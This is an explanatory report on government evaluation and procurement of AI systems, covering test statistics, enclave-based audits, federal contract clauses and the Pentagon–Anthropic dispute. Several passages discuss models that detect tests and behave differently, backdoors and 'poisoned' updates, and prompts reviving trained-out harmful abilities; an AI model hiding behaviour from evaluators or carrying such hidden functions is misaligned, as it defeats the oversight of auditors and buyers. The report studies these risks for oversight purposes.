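In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean test result should change someone's mind. Suppose an official thinks a model gives a harmful answer to either one in 1,000 prompts or one in 2,000, and considers the two rates equally likely. She runs AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts, and sees no harmful answers. This should lower her estimate of the chance of the worse rate only from 50 percent to about 44 percent. If the two possible rates had been one in 100 and one in 200, the same result would have lowered it to about 7 percent. Kaur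 checked eight test suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Inspectors can learn more from a better test than from a larger one. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and against a safe one only 10 percent of the time. By Kaur's calculation, one unsuccessful attack by this team provides as much evidence that a model is safe as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure would provide that its failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. Kaur invented the percentages as an illustration, and someone would have to estimate them for a real team. Still, the example gives inspectors a good reason to seek deeper access and skilled staff before they ask for more prompts.

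The bound also applies only to the mix of inputs the tests were drawn from. Suppose the 300,000 test records all came from civilian hospitals, and one in 1,000 of the veterans' records is an old military form that the system always misreads. The system would make 10,000 errors in 10 million uses, a hundred times what the bound allows, though the bound would still be correct for civilian records. Testing another million civilian records would not help, because they contain no military forms. An attacker makes this worse by looking for inputs that nobody tested.

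*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses how likely the next use of a system is to produce a kind of failure that nobody has seen before. A classic estimate from 1953 divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 12 kinds of failure have each turned up once in 10,000 trials, the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind is about 0.12 percent. The paper replaces this estimate with an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer looks at the results and whenever it decides to stop. Ordinary bounds don't stay valid, because a developer who keeps checking until the figure looks good enough has many chances to get a good figure by luck. The basic method requires test inputs drawn from the same mix as real use. An extension covers cases where the two mixes differ,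 but the tester has to know how they differ, so the hospital could correct for the military forms only if someone had realised that they mattered.

All these calculations assume that a model treats a test like any other input. It may not do so if it recognises the test, and adding more tests of the same kind will not solve this problem. Kaur argues that if a model behaves the same way whenever it detects a test, thousands of clean results reveal no more than one would.

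### Would the weights be enough?

Since testing has these limits, a government might demand a copy of the weights. The official would need enough chips to run the model, and the developer's software to run it properly. To retrain it as a test, she would also need settings that developers choose after weeks or months of trials. Even then, she would lack the rest of the system the hospital uses, including its standing instructions, filters and connections to other software. Charnock and colleagues point out that changes to this surrounding software can greatly alter what a system can do even when the model stays the same.

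With the weights, specialists can also try interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One common tool is a probe, a small program that learns to detect whether the model's internal activity contains some piece of information. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot tells liberal and conservative users what each group wants to hear. With black-box access she can only try many conversations and look for differences, but with white-box access she can check whether a probe can tell the two groups apart from the model's internal activity. If it can't, she has stronger evidence that the chatbot does not tailor its answers this way, though a more sophisticated probe might still succeed. If it can, she knows the information is there but not whether the model uses it.

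Research from 2025 has strengthened the case for this kind of access. According to Charnock and colleagues, researchers who altered models' internal states or retrained them found dangerous abilities that ordinary prompting had missed. Other researchers have used internal patterns associated with lying and honesty to examine what a model represents. These methods can show that an ability or pattern is present, but they provide much weaker evidence that no others exist, because researchers mainly find what they look for.

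Ruling out a whole class of failures would require understanding the model's computation well enough to predict how it would respond to inputs that nobody has tried. In 2024, Casper and colleagues pointed to thorough explanations of how networks perform simple tasks, but described extending such work to large models as an open problem. The problem remained in April 2026, when Rost argued that weights and training logs would not be enough to determine how a frontier model will behave.

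The developers face the same limit. A company can report what data it used, how the model scored and what changed between versions. But because developers do not fully understand their own models, it often cannot explain why the model left out one patient's allergy and included another's. Users have found prompts that bring back harmful abilities developers believed they had trained out, which suggests the companies did not know exactly what they had removed. So a developer that tells the official it cannot explain a failure may be telling the truth. She can still ask how often the failure occurs and what the company has done about it.

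If an inspector takes a copy of the model, that copy must also be guarded, because anyone who steals it can run it and retrain it to remove its safeguards. For most purposes, the inspector would do better to examine the model where it is.

### Testing a model without taking a copy

The simplest way to inspect a frontier model is through an interface on the developer's own servers. The auditor submits a program that examines the model's internals, the servers run it, and the auditor receives only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. OpenAI offered a small part of it in 2023, when it let customers retrain GPT-3.5 without seeing the weights. Deciding which results to release is difficult, because an auditor can sometimes use detailed results to work out a model's size and design, and perhaps some of its weights.

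Auditors can also work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Nuclear inspectors similarly visit the sites they inspect, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them, from about 80 countries. Visits cost more than remote access but give auditors more freedom, and auditors can sign confidentiality agreements much like those that bind the company's own staff.

Both arrangements usually let the developer see the tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) finds this weakness in many proposals for secure audits. If the developer trains on the questions, even by accident, the test loses its value. A government has another reason to keep its questions secret, because those about biological weapons might reveal what it knows or fears.

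Secure enclaves are meant to protect both the developer and the evaluator. An enclave is a protected area of a computer chip whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two parties can use one. They first agree on the software that will run inside. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software, and each party checks that it matches what they agreed on. The developer then sends in its model's weights and the evaluator sends in its questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases only the results that both parties approved, and shuts down. Neither party has to trust the other with its secrets, but each has to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company will not conspire against it.

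The method has moved from demonstration to a first real use in about two years. In 2024 Anthropic, the UK's AI institute and the non-profit OpenMined tried it with GPT-2, a model from 2019, and a set of biology questions. The evaluation took under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), but the model and the questions were both public, so neither side risked exposing anything private. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues then built a prototype that ran typical safety tests on Llama-3.1, whose weights anyone can download (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). Trask and colleagues later tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps private, on questions that no model had processed before. AVERI, an auditing institute, held the keys to the questions and the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its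 own private questions.

That is real progress, but some of the protection still rested on trust. Google could not rewrite all of its software so that outsiders could inspect it, and AVERI accepted this. Google also owned the cloud service and helped verify the fingerprint, so the company under test held several of the roles that the design tries to separate. Many of the paper's authors work at Google, though they state these limits openly. The trial used a small model on one chip, while the largest models run on many chips at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trustworthy output from a single chip may not tell auditors enough about the largest models.

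Enclaves could also help the hospital detect a change of version that it may not otherwise notice. Schnabl and colleagues propose a scheme in which audit results go into a public register and users can check that the model answering them is the one that passed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service, already on sale, that does part of this by letting customers verify which model and standing instructions are in use. With such a check, a hospital would know that it was getting the version it had approved, but it would learn nothing new about how good that version was.

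Negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code are now bigger obstacles than the enclave itself. Trask and colleagues found that most of the delay came from people doing this work, and they put the enclave's computing overhead at under 5 percent. An agency without lawyers and programmers for this work would have to borrow them before it could run its first test.

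## What does a government find out when it buys an AI system?

An agency can buy an AI system without running any of the tests described so far, in which case it knows only what it learns through the purchase. Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* summarises the cycle that US federal purchases follow, from identifying risks and researching the market to managing the contract and closing it out. The table follows the official at the veterans' hospital through such a purchase.

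| Step | What she learns | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Which errors would harm patients | Her own doctors |
| Market research | What is for sale and what its makers claim | Vendors, other hospitals |
| Disclosure | What the product is for, and sometimes how it was built and tested | The vendor |
| Security authorisation | How well the cloud service protects records | The cloud company and its assessors |
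| Testing | How often the system errs on her records | Her own staff |
| Contract | What the vendor will agree to report | The vendor's negotiators |
| Updates | That the model has changed or soon will | The vendor, who may have to ask the developer |
| Exit | Which data and routines she can take elsewhere | Her own staff, the next vendor |

### Deciding what to ask for

When the official writes the requirement, she knows more than the vendors do about which omissions are dangerous and which are only annoying, because she can ask her doctors. Every vendor will offer "accurate summaries" if she asks for them, but she can check a specific requirement, such as that the system omit a recorded allergy from no more than one summary in 1,000. By the earlier arithmetic, she would need about 3,000 summaries without such an omission.

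She may also commit to the wrong requirement, because her staff have not yet seen what the system does well. Commercial AI firms also dislike fixed requirements. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at these firms about the Pentagon as a customer, then interviewed some of them. They found the Pentagon attractive despite how it buys. They preferred contracts that are awarded quickly and that both sides negotiate and revise as they work, rather than fixed requirements and rules unknown in the commercial market. Bowne recommended that the Pentagon prioritize training in AI and commercial contracts, which should also help its staff judge competing bids.

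These are sellers' views, and sellers have a reason to prefer contracts without fixed requirements, because the customer will then find it harder to show that the seller failed to deliver. Bowne also finished his research in early 2023, before the Pentagon bought chatbots on any scale. Still, buyers can benefit from the kind of contract these firms prefer. Under a short prototype contract, the hospital's doctors could try a system for a month, and the official could write the full requirement once she had seen its mistakes.

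### What vendors disclose

Agencies have long used systems they knew little about. For a 2018 study of algorithms in government, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent open-records requests to 42 US agencies. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found governments consistently had no access to basic information, such as what data a system had learned from or which facts it used to reach a decision. An agency without this information cannot explain its decisions to the public, even if it wants to.

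Kuehnert and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, studied a widely used attempt to solve this problem. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023, asks vendors to complete an "AI FactSheet" with 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, data, testing and oversight. The researchers scored 39 completed sheets from 1 to 3 on several topics. They also interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten who worked for public bodies.

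Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got full marks on that topic. Twenty-two got the lowest mark on training data. One vendor wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but did not describe them. Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned some measure of quality. Other vendors gave a number that nobody could interpret, such as 90 percent accuracy in internal testing. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so a buyer could not use the sheets to compare two products' accuracy.

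When asked about performance, some vendors reported how much time their product saved. One claimed that its product cut the time spent writing reports by 70 to 90 percent. Saving time matters to a busy hospital, but a tool that summarises records can also save time by leaving out information.

Vendors stayed silent partly because they feared competitors. Public records laws let outsiders request documents that an agency holds, and one vendor expected whatever it wrote to end up with its rivals. Other vendors could not have answered fully because they had built their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and had no access to information about its training data. Many also treated the sheet as an advertisement, understandably, since the coalition publishes sheets in a searchable register where customers may first come across a product. Some buyers did not want technical detail.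 One finance specialist in city government cared only about how a product would solve the problem.

A stricter form would not deal with all of these causes. A vendor that fears its rivals might reveal more under a confidentiality agreement, if the law lets the agency keep the document private. A vendor that does not know what went into the model needs an answer from the developer. If a vendor is simply advertising, the buyer has to test the product or find someone who has tested it.

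The study covers voluntary answers from companies that sell to local governments, so a large federal buyer with a compulsory form might learn more. The researchers also volunteered in the coalition's work, though their findings are unfavorable to the FactSheet. They still think it is useful for starting a conversation. For example, if a vendor writes that it controls bias through human review, the agency can ask who the reviewers are and what they check. One city privacy specialist recalled that a vendor had answered as well as it could because it trusted the city not to use the answers against it.

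### What a security authorisation covers

Federal agencies rely on FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, to assess whether a cloud service protects government data. Authorisation shows an agency that the service has met federal standards for matters such as who can reach the records and how the company handles an intrusion. It does not show whether the AI model reads those records correctly, so an authorised service can still produce a summary that omits a patient's allergy.

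In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its catalogue for public bodies. While developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sought FedRAMP security approval, a slow process, they had offered their models through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. Moving a model to an approved cloud changes who protects the data but does not improve the model's performance in a field such as medicine.

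Local agencies use private certificates such as SOC 2, which covers a company's security practices, in much the same way. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies treat them as a rough sign of good organisation, and that no comparable certificate exists for a model's behaviour, bias or suitability for a particular job. Officials may therefore know much more about a vendor's security than about the model they are buying.

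### Trying the system out

The vendor usually chooses the examples in a demonstration, so the official should use a trial to test examples she chooses herself, including the old military forms and the patients with several conditions. Even if her staff compare 300 summaries with the original records and find no serious error, they will have ruled out only common faults. She should also have them record how often doctors open the full record instead of relying on the summary.

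Trials take staff time, so small agencies, which have the fewest people to spare, are the most tempted to rely on the vendor's figures instead. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that governments share their experiences as customers, so that a hospital without time for a long trial could at least learn what went wrong elsewhere.

### What federal rules entitle an agency to see

Two memoranda from OMB, the White House budget office, set the general rules for buying AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells agencies to check whether they can move their data and connect the product to other systems, to avoid costly dependence on one vendor. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) carries out President Trump's executive order against "woke AI". Under this memorandum, agencies must require that the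 language models they buy answer factual questions truthfully and do not slant answers towards an ideology.

Agencies need documents to check this, and can use them for other purposes too. The Pentagon issued its own instructions in October 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Vendors may have to supply their usage policy, model documentation, materials for users and a way to report bad answers, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. For riskier uses, officials may also ask about training, evaluations and safeguards. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation.

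Most frontier developers already publish a usage policy and some documentation, so the optional items are more valuable, but an official has to know enough to ask for them. A company that sells someone else's model may have to disclose the filters and standing instructions it has added. But the Pentagon accepts that the available information will depend on the contractor's relationship with the developer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

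Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The second memorandum does not bind national security systems. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director intervenes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

A GSA contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 gives agencies more specific rights. The clause covers purchases through GSA in which a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The next table draws on that article as well as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

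| What the contractor must provide | When |
|---|---|
| Notice of a material change, such as a replacement model | 30 days beforehand |
| Notice that the model's provider is retiring it | 5 business days after the provider's own notice |
| Notice of a material change that makes the model notably less safe, less truthful or more biased | Within 7 days |
| Notice of a material breach of the clause | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
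| Notice of a security incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |
| A summary of the steps the system recorded | Available during use |

The last item could help the hospital trace a fault. If the system looked up three documents before writing a summary that left out a patient's allergy, the official could see whether the allergy record was among them. If it was, she still would not know why the summary left the allergy out, because the contractor does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

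The agency may also run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety or anything else it chooses, and it may suspend the system at any time. These rights are strong if the agency has staff who can design the tests and another way to get the work done without the system, but they may change little for a hospital that has neither.

The notice periods have a similar weakness, because the contractor has to detect a decline before it can report one. Suppose the system writes 2,000 summaries a day and an update raises its error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 200. It would then write about 70 faulty summaries a week instead of 14. The contractor could wait until the seventh day to report the change and still comply. If nobody measured the error rate, or the contractor did not consider the change material, the hospital might never hear about it.

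The clause also doesn't cover every developer. A contractor must pass its duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. If the contractor runs a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, the developer may never handle the data and would then owe the agency nothing under the clause. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews defended this approach, arguing that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". The rule is sensible for protecting patients' privacy, but it gives the hospital little information about how the model was made. Legal 500 points out that contractors may depend on the model's provider for facts that the contractors must report.

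### Who owns what when the contract ends

At the end of the contract, the contractor must help the agency export its data in open formats and then delete its own copies, including versions of the model trained on that data. Deletion protects patients but can destroy evidence. If doctors discover a year later that the summaries omitted allergies, they cannot rerun the model version that produced them unless the contracting officer ordered the contractor to keep it.

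Data rights are the contract terms that set who may use, copy or change the data and software involved. Under GSA's clause, the agency owns its data and anything the contractor builds specifically for it, while the contractor keeps the underlying model. The hospital might therefore own the adjustments that taught a model its doctors' abbreviations but be unable to use them without the underlying model. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), contractors also keep general improvements that don't use or reveal government data.

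The Maven Smart System, the targeting platform described earlier, shows how much can depend on this division. Project Maven began in 2017, and the military has used the platform in strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, according to Toh and Mullins. Public money helped develop the platform, but Palantir owns it. Even if the military owns every sensor record in it, a company replacing Palantir would need its own software to connect those records and present them to officers, who would have to learn the new software while operations continued.

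*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) describes similar lock-in across government, where ministries share data pipelines built around one vendor. Lock-in also affects what a customer can find out, because a vendor that expects to keep the contract whatever happens has less reason to answer awkward questions. Toh and Mullins argue that renting leaves the military with limited ability to oversee the models, algorithms and data behind its decisions.

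If the Pentagon had owned Maven, it could have hired another company to examine or maintain the platform, though ownership alone would not have revealed how the models inside it behave. Ownership would probably have had drawbacks too. Palantir might have charged more at the start, and it would have had less reason to improve a platform it could not keep, as the model of Hart and colleagues predicts.

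### Why governments buy commercial systems anyway

Speed is the reason officials give most readily. In the White House's *White House Releases New Policies on Federal Agency AI Use and Procurement* (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blames bureaucracy and outdated procurement for a widening gap in federal adoption of AI. GSA has since cut more than 480 pages and 110 clauses from the main federal purchasing rules to focus on commercial products, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Plans Refresh of Major GWACs by End of January*. Delay can also do harm. While a hospital spends a year perfecting its AI contract, its doctors keep reading long records without help and missing allergies.

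Commercial products are cheaper because the developer spreads the cost of training over all its customers, and no agency could afford to build a comparable model. They are also usually better, since industry produces nearly all the leading models. A hospital also benefits when other customers find a fault first and the developer repairs it for everyone. Even Toh and Mullins accept that buying commercial technology can save money when the government does it well.

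This case is strongest for tasks that many customers share, such as drafting letters, because thousands of businesses will complain if a model does them badly. Banks and law firms will not discover that a model misreads radar tracks, because they do not use it for that. For military and other specialised uses, the government is buying a product that other customers have tested mainly on different work, so it needs to find out more for itself.

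### Terms that would tell the buyer more

The most useful addition to the hospital's contract would be a confidential report of the failures the vendor and the developer already know about in tasks like hers. A general description of the model would be less useful, because she could not tell which parts applied to medical records. GSA considered a related duty in the March draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), contractors would have had to disclose certain findings and document their compliance with various controls. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that by June GSA had withdrawn a broad licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and added an exception for trade secrets to the documentation duties. That exception is reasonable for training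 methods, but it would defeat the purpose of a failure report if vendors could use it to withhold known errors.

The second term would give her access to the old and new versions at the same time whenever the model changes, so she could run the same 3,000 records through both and see whether the new one omits more allergies. GSA's March draft also included this term. Legal 500's account of the final clause lists 30 days' notice of a replacement and a duty to make best efforts to provide the successor to a retired model, but no period of overlap. Someone would have to pay for the chips that keep the old version running.

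If the hospital buys through a contractor, the developer also has to promise to answer questions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use in administrative decisions, recording its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. It also proposes that an update trigger a new legal process when it in effect changes the rule an agency applies. An agency could not complete such a dossier if its contractor knew only the model's name.

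Small contractors would have the most trouble obtaining this promise because they have little influence over frontier developers. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports that the Pentagon's existing demands could already deter smaller and less traditional bidders, partly because officials may apply broad wording unevenly. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called some of the duties in GSA's June draft unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Buyers should take these sellers' concerns seriously, because if disclosure terms drive away all but two or three large suppliers, an agency will know more about each supplier but find it harder to leave any of them.

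Agencies can limit this cost by asking for extra terms only where mistakes would do serious harm. The Pentagon already lets officials adapt its model terms to the risk and complexity of a purchase. A tool that summarises medical records probably needs all the terms above, but one that drafts meeting invitations needs none. The contract should also let the hospital share its test results with other public bodies. Vendors may charge for that permission, since they could then lose several customers over one bad result. GSA could negotiate it once for every agency that buys from its catalogue.

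## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic turn on?

Most of the contract terms discussed so far protect the buyer, but a developer's usage policy restricts the buyer. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on two such restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. Two courts have ruled on that decision under different statutes and reached opposite results.

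Judge Rita Lin set out the facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government did not dispute most of them, though many of the technical facts come from sworn statements by Anthropic's staff.

### From Claude Gov to the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic makes for national security customers and supplies through its partners' platforms. Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for this work, allowing the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision.

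For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. Its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support Top Secret projects. In June 2025 the government authorised Claude for its most sensitive unclassified data. The Pentagon's files record no supply chain concern about the company before 2 March 2026.

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all of the department's contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

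Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, from early December. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February he met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a procurement-law category that lets an agency exclude a supplier whose products might endanger government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods needed for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

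Judge Lin found these threats inconsistent, because one implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger. The threats are compatible if the Pentagon feared losing a system it had come to need, but they make much less sense if it feared sabotage, since forcing a saboteur to keep supplying the armed forces would prolong the danger.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Michael then completed a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4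 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### What each side claimed to know

Anthropic based much of its case on what it knew about Claude. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. He wrote on 15 January that Anthropic's proposals were based on its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. In his public statement he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

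This argument is strongest for weapons, because a developer sees its model fail in tests that customers don't observe. But the Pentagon had to take much of it on trust. The Northern District of California's account of Amodei's explanations mentions no failure rates that Michael's staff could have checked. If Anthropic had confidentially shared a set of failed targeting tests, the two sides could have discussed those results and not only each other's motives.

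Anthropic's argument about surveillance was only partly technical. It feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which is a claim about the model's behaviour. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It may be right, but knowing how its model works does not give a developer special authority on what the law should allow. Anthropic also said that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which is a reason for a company to decline a sale whether or not it knows more than the customer.

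The Pentagon based its case on authority. Hegseth told Amodei that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. On this view, the law already limits what the military may do, elected leaders answer for its decisions, and a company should not add limits of its own. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to either restriction. For an officer in the middle of an operation, that call could take too long even if Anthropic agreed to the exception.

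He also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the work. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop Claude from being used.

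Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the vendor of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. The concern is reasonable, because a commander planning an operation needs to know whether a system will do what she asks. But the telephone call would have applied only to exceptions to the two restrictions, and Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

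The Pentagon also argued from what it did not know about Claude. Michael's memorandum warned that the department would have to "operate a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways into a system). Officials could not see everything inside Claude, so using it required them to trust Anthropic, which they no longer did.

### What Anthropic could do to a model in use

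Whether Anthropic "controlled" the black box was a factual question, and most of the answer is in the California record. The table lists the ways a developer might limit or interfere with a customer's use of its model.

| Possible method | What the California record shows for Claude Gov |
|---|---|
| Usage policy | Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude |
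| Live monitoring | The system recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see them and the monitor could not intervene |
| Remote shut-off or alteration | Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a deployed model |
| Replacement with a new version | The Pentagon decided when to deploy it, after testing |

A deployed Claude model's weights do not change as people use it. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test the new model with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

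The Pentagon was therefore in a much better position than the official at the veterans' hospital, whose vendor might change the model while her doctors are using it. The department's staff could also judge Claude's performance on military tasks better than Anthropic could, because the company knew how Claude had behaved in training and in its own tests but could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

The table does not cover what a model learned in training. A developer can influence a deployed model without having access to it, because the developer has already decided which requests the model should refuse. Michael's memorandum focused on interference during operations, which Anthropic could not carry out. The effects of training became central later, when the case reached the appeals court in Washington.

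### From remote shut-off to poisoned updates

The government changed its account of the danger as the case went on. In the memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. On 17 March he told the court under oath that Anthropic was reasonably likely to change Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In another declaration on 24 March, he discussed only the risk from model updates.

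By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version of Claude, trained to behave in ways the Pentagon had not approved. They wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model.

Judge Lin thought it more likely that officials had settled on the punishment first and looked for reasons afterwards than that the department had corrected a mistake once it had better information. Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract. He did not explain how Anthropic could have gained access to a deployed model. His own department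 could have answered part of that question, because its staff tested each version before approving it.

The fear of poisoned updates is harder to dismiss, because tests cannot rule out a rare behaviour or one that a model hides when it detects a test. A developer that objects to certain uses might also have a motive to train its next model to do them badly. But the government offered no evidence that its existing tests would miss such a change, and it did not claim that its audit of Claude had found tampering. Any developer could poison an update, but according to the government, Anthropic was different because officials no longer trusted it.

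The government's fear of a secret update was also hard to reconcile with how it negotiated. The government said that Anthropic might alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed, in which case signing an "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed the danger. Yet Hegseth had offered to drop the matter if Anthropic signed, and Michael was still trying to get that signature after the designation.

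### Why the two courts disagreed

Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. On 27 August Judge Lin held that Anthropic's conduct did not fit this description, because the company had argued openly about contract terms and the Pentagon had no articulable reason to suspect secret sabotage.

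The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority noted that the 2018 law refers to "any person", while the older statute refers to an adversary. RedState reports that the majority concluded the government did not have to show a bad motive.

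The majority's argument depends on the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may manipulate a product's design or operation to deny, disrupt or otherwise affect how it functions. Anthropic argued that Congress meant acts such as sabotage and malicious code. Katsas answered that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so manipulation was a "certainty" and not just a risk. He added that the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered authorised and necessary.

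The table compares the rulings. Its account of the appeals court also draws on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, and Anthropic's rehearing petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

| Question | California court, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Appeals court majority, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
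|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What must the government fear? | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Manipulation, which can mean to "arrange, operate, or control" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Did the evidence support the designation? | No | Yes, there was "ample support" |
| Did the missing procedure matter? | Yes, Hegseth might have changed his mind | No, his decision would have been the same |
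| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |

The courts differed less on the facts in the first four rows than their rulings suggest. Neither found that Anthropic had tampered with Claude or acted with malice. They disagreed mainly about what each statute requires. Under § 3252, the government needs a specific reason to suspect hostile conduct, so doubts about what a model might do favour the vendor. Under the majority's reading of § 4713, the vendor's ordinary control over its own product can be enough, and the Secretary decides how much risk to accept.

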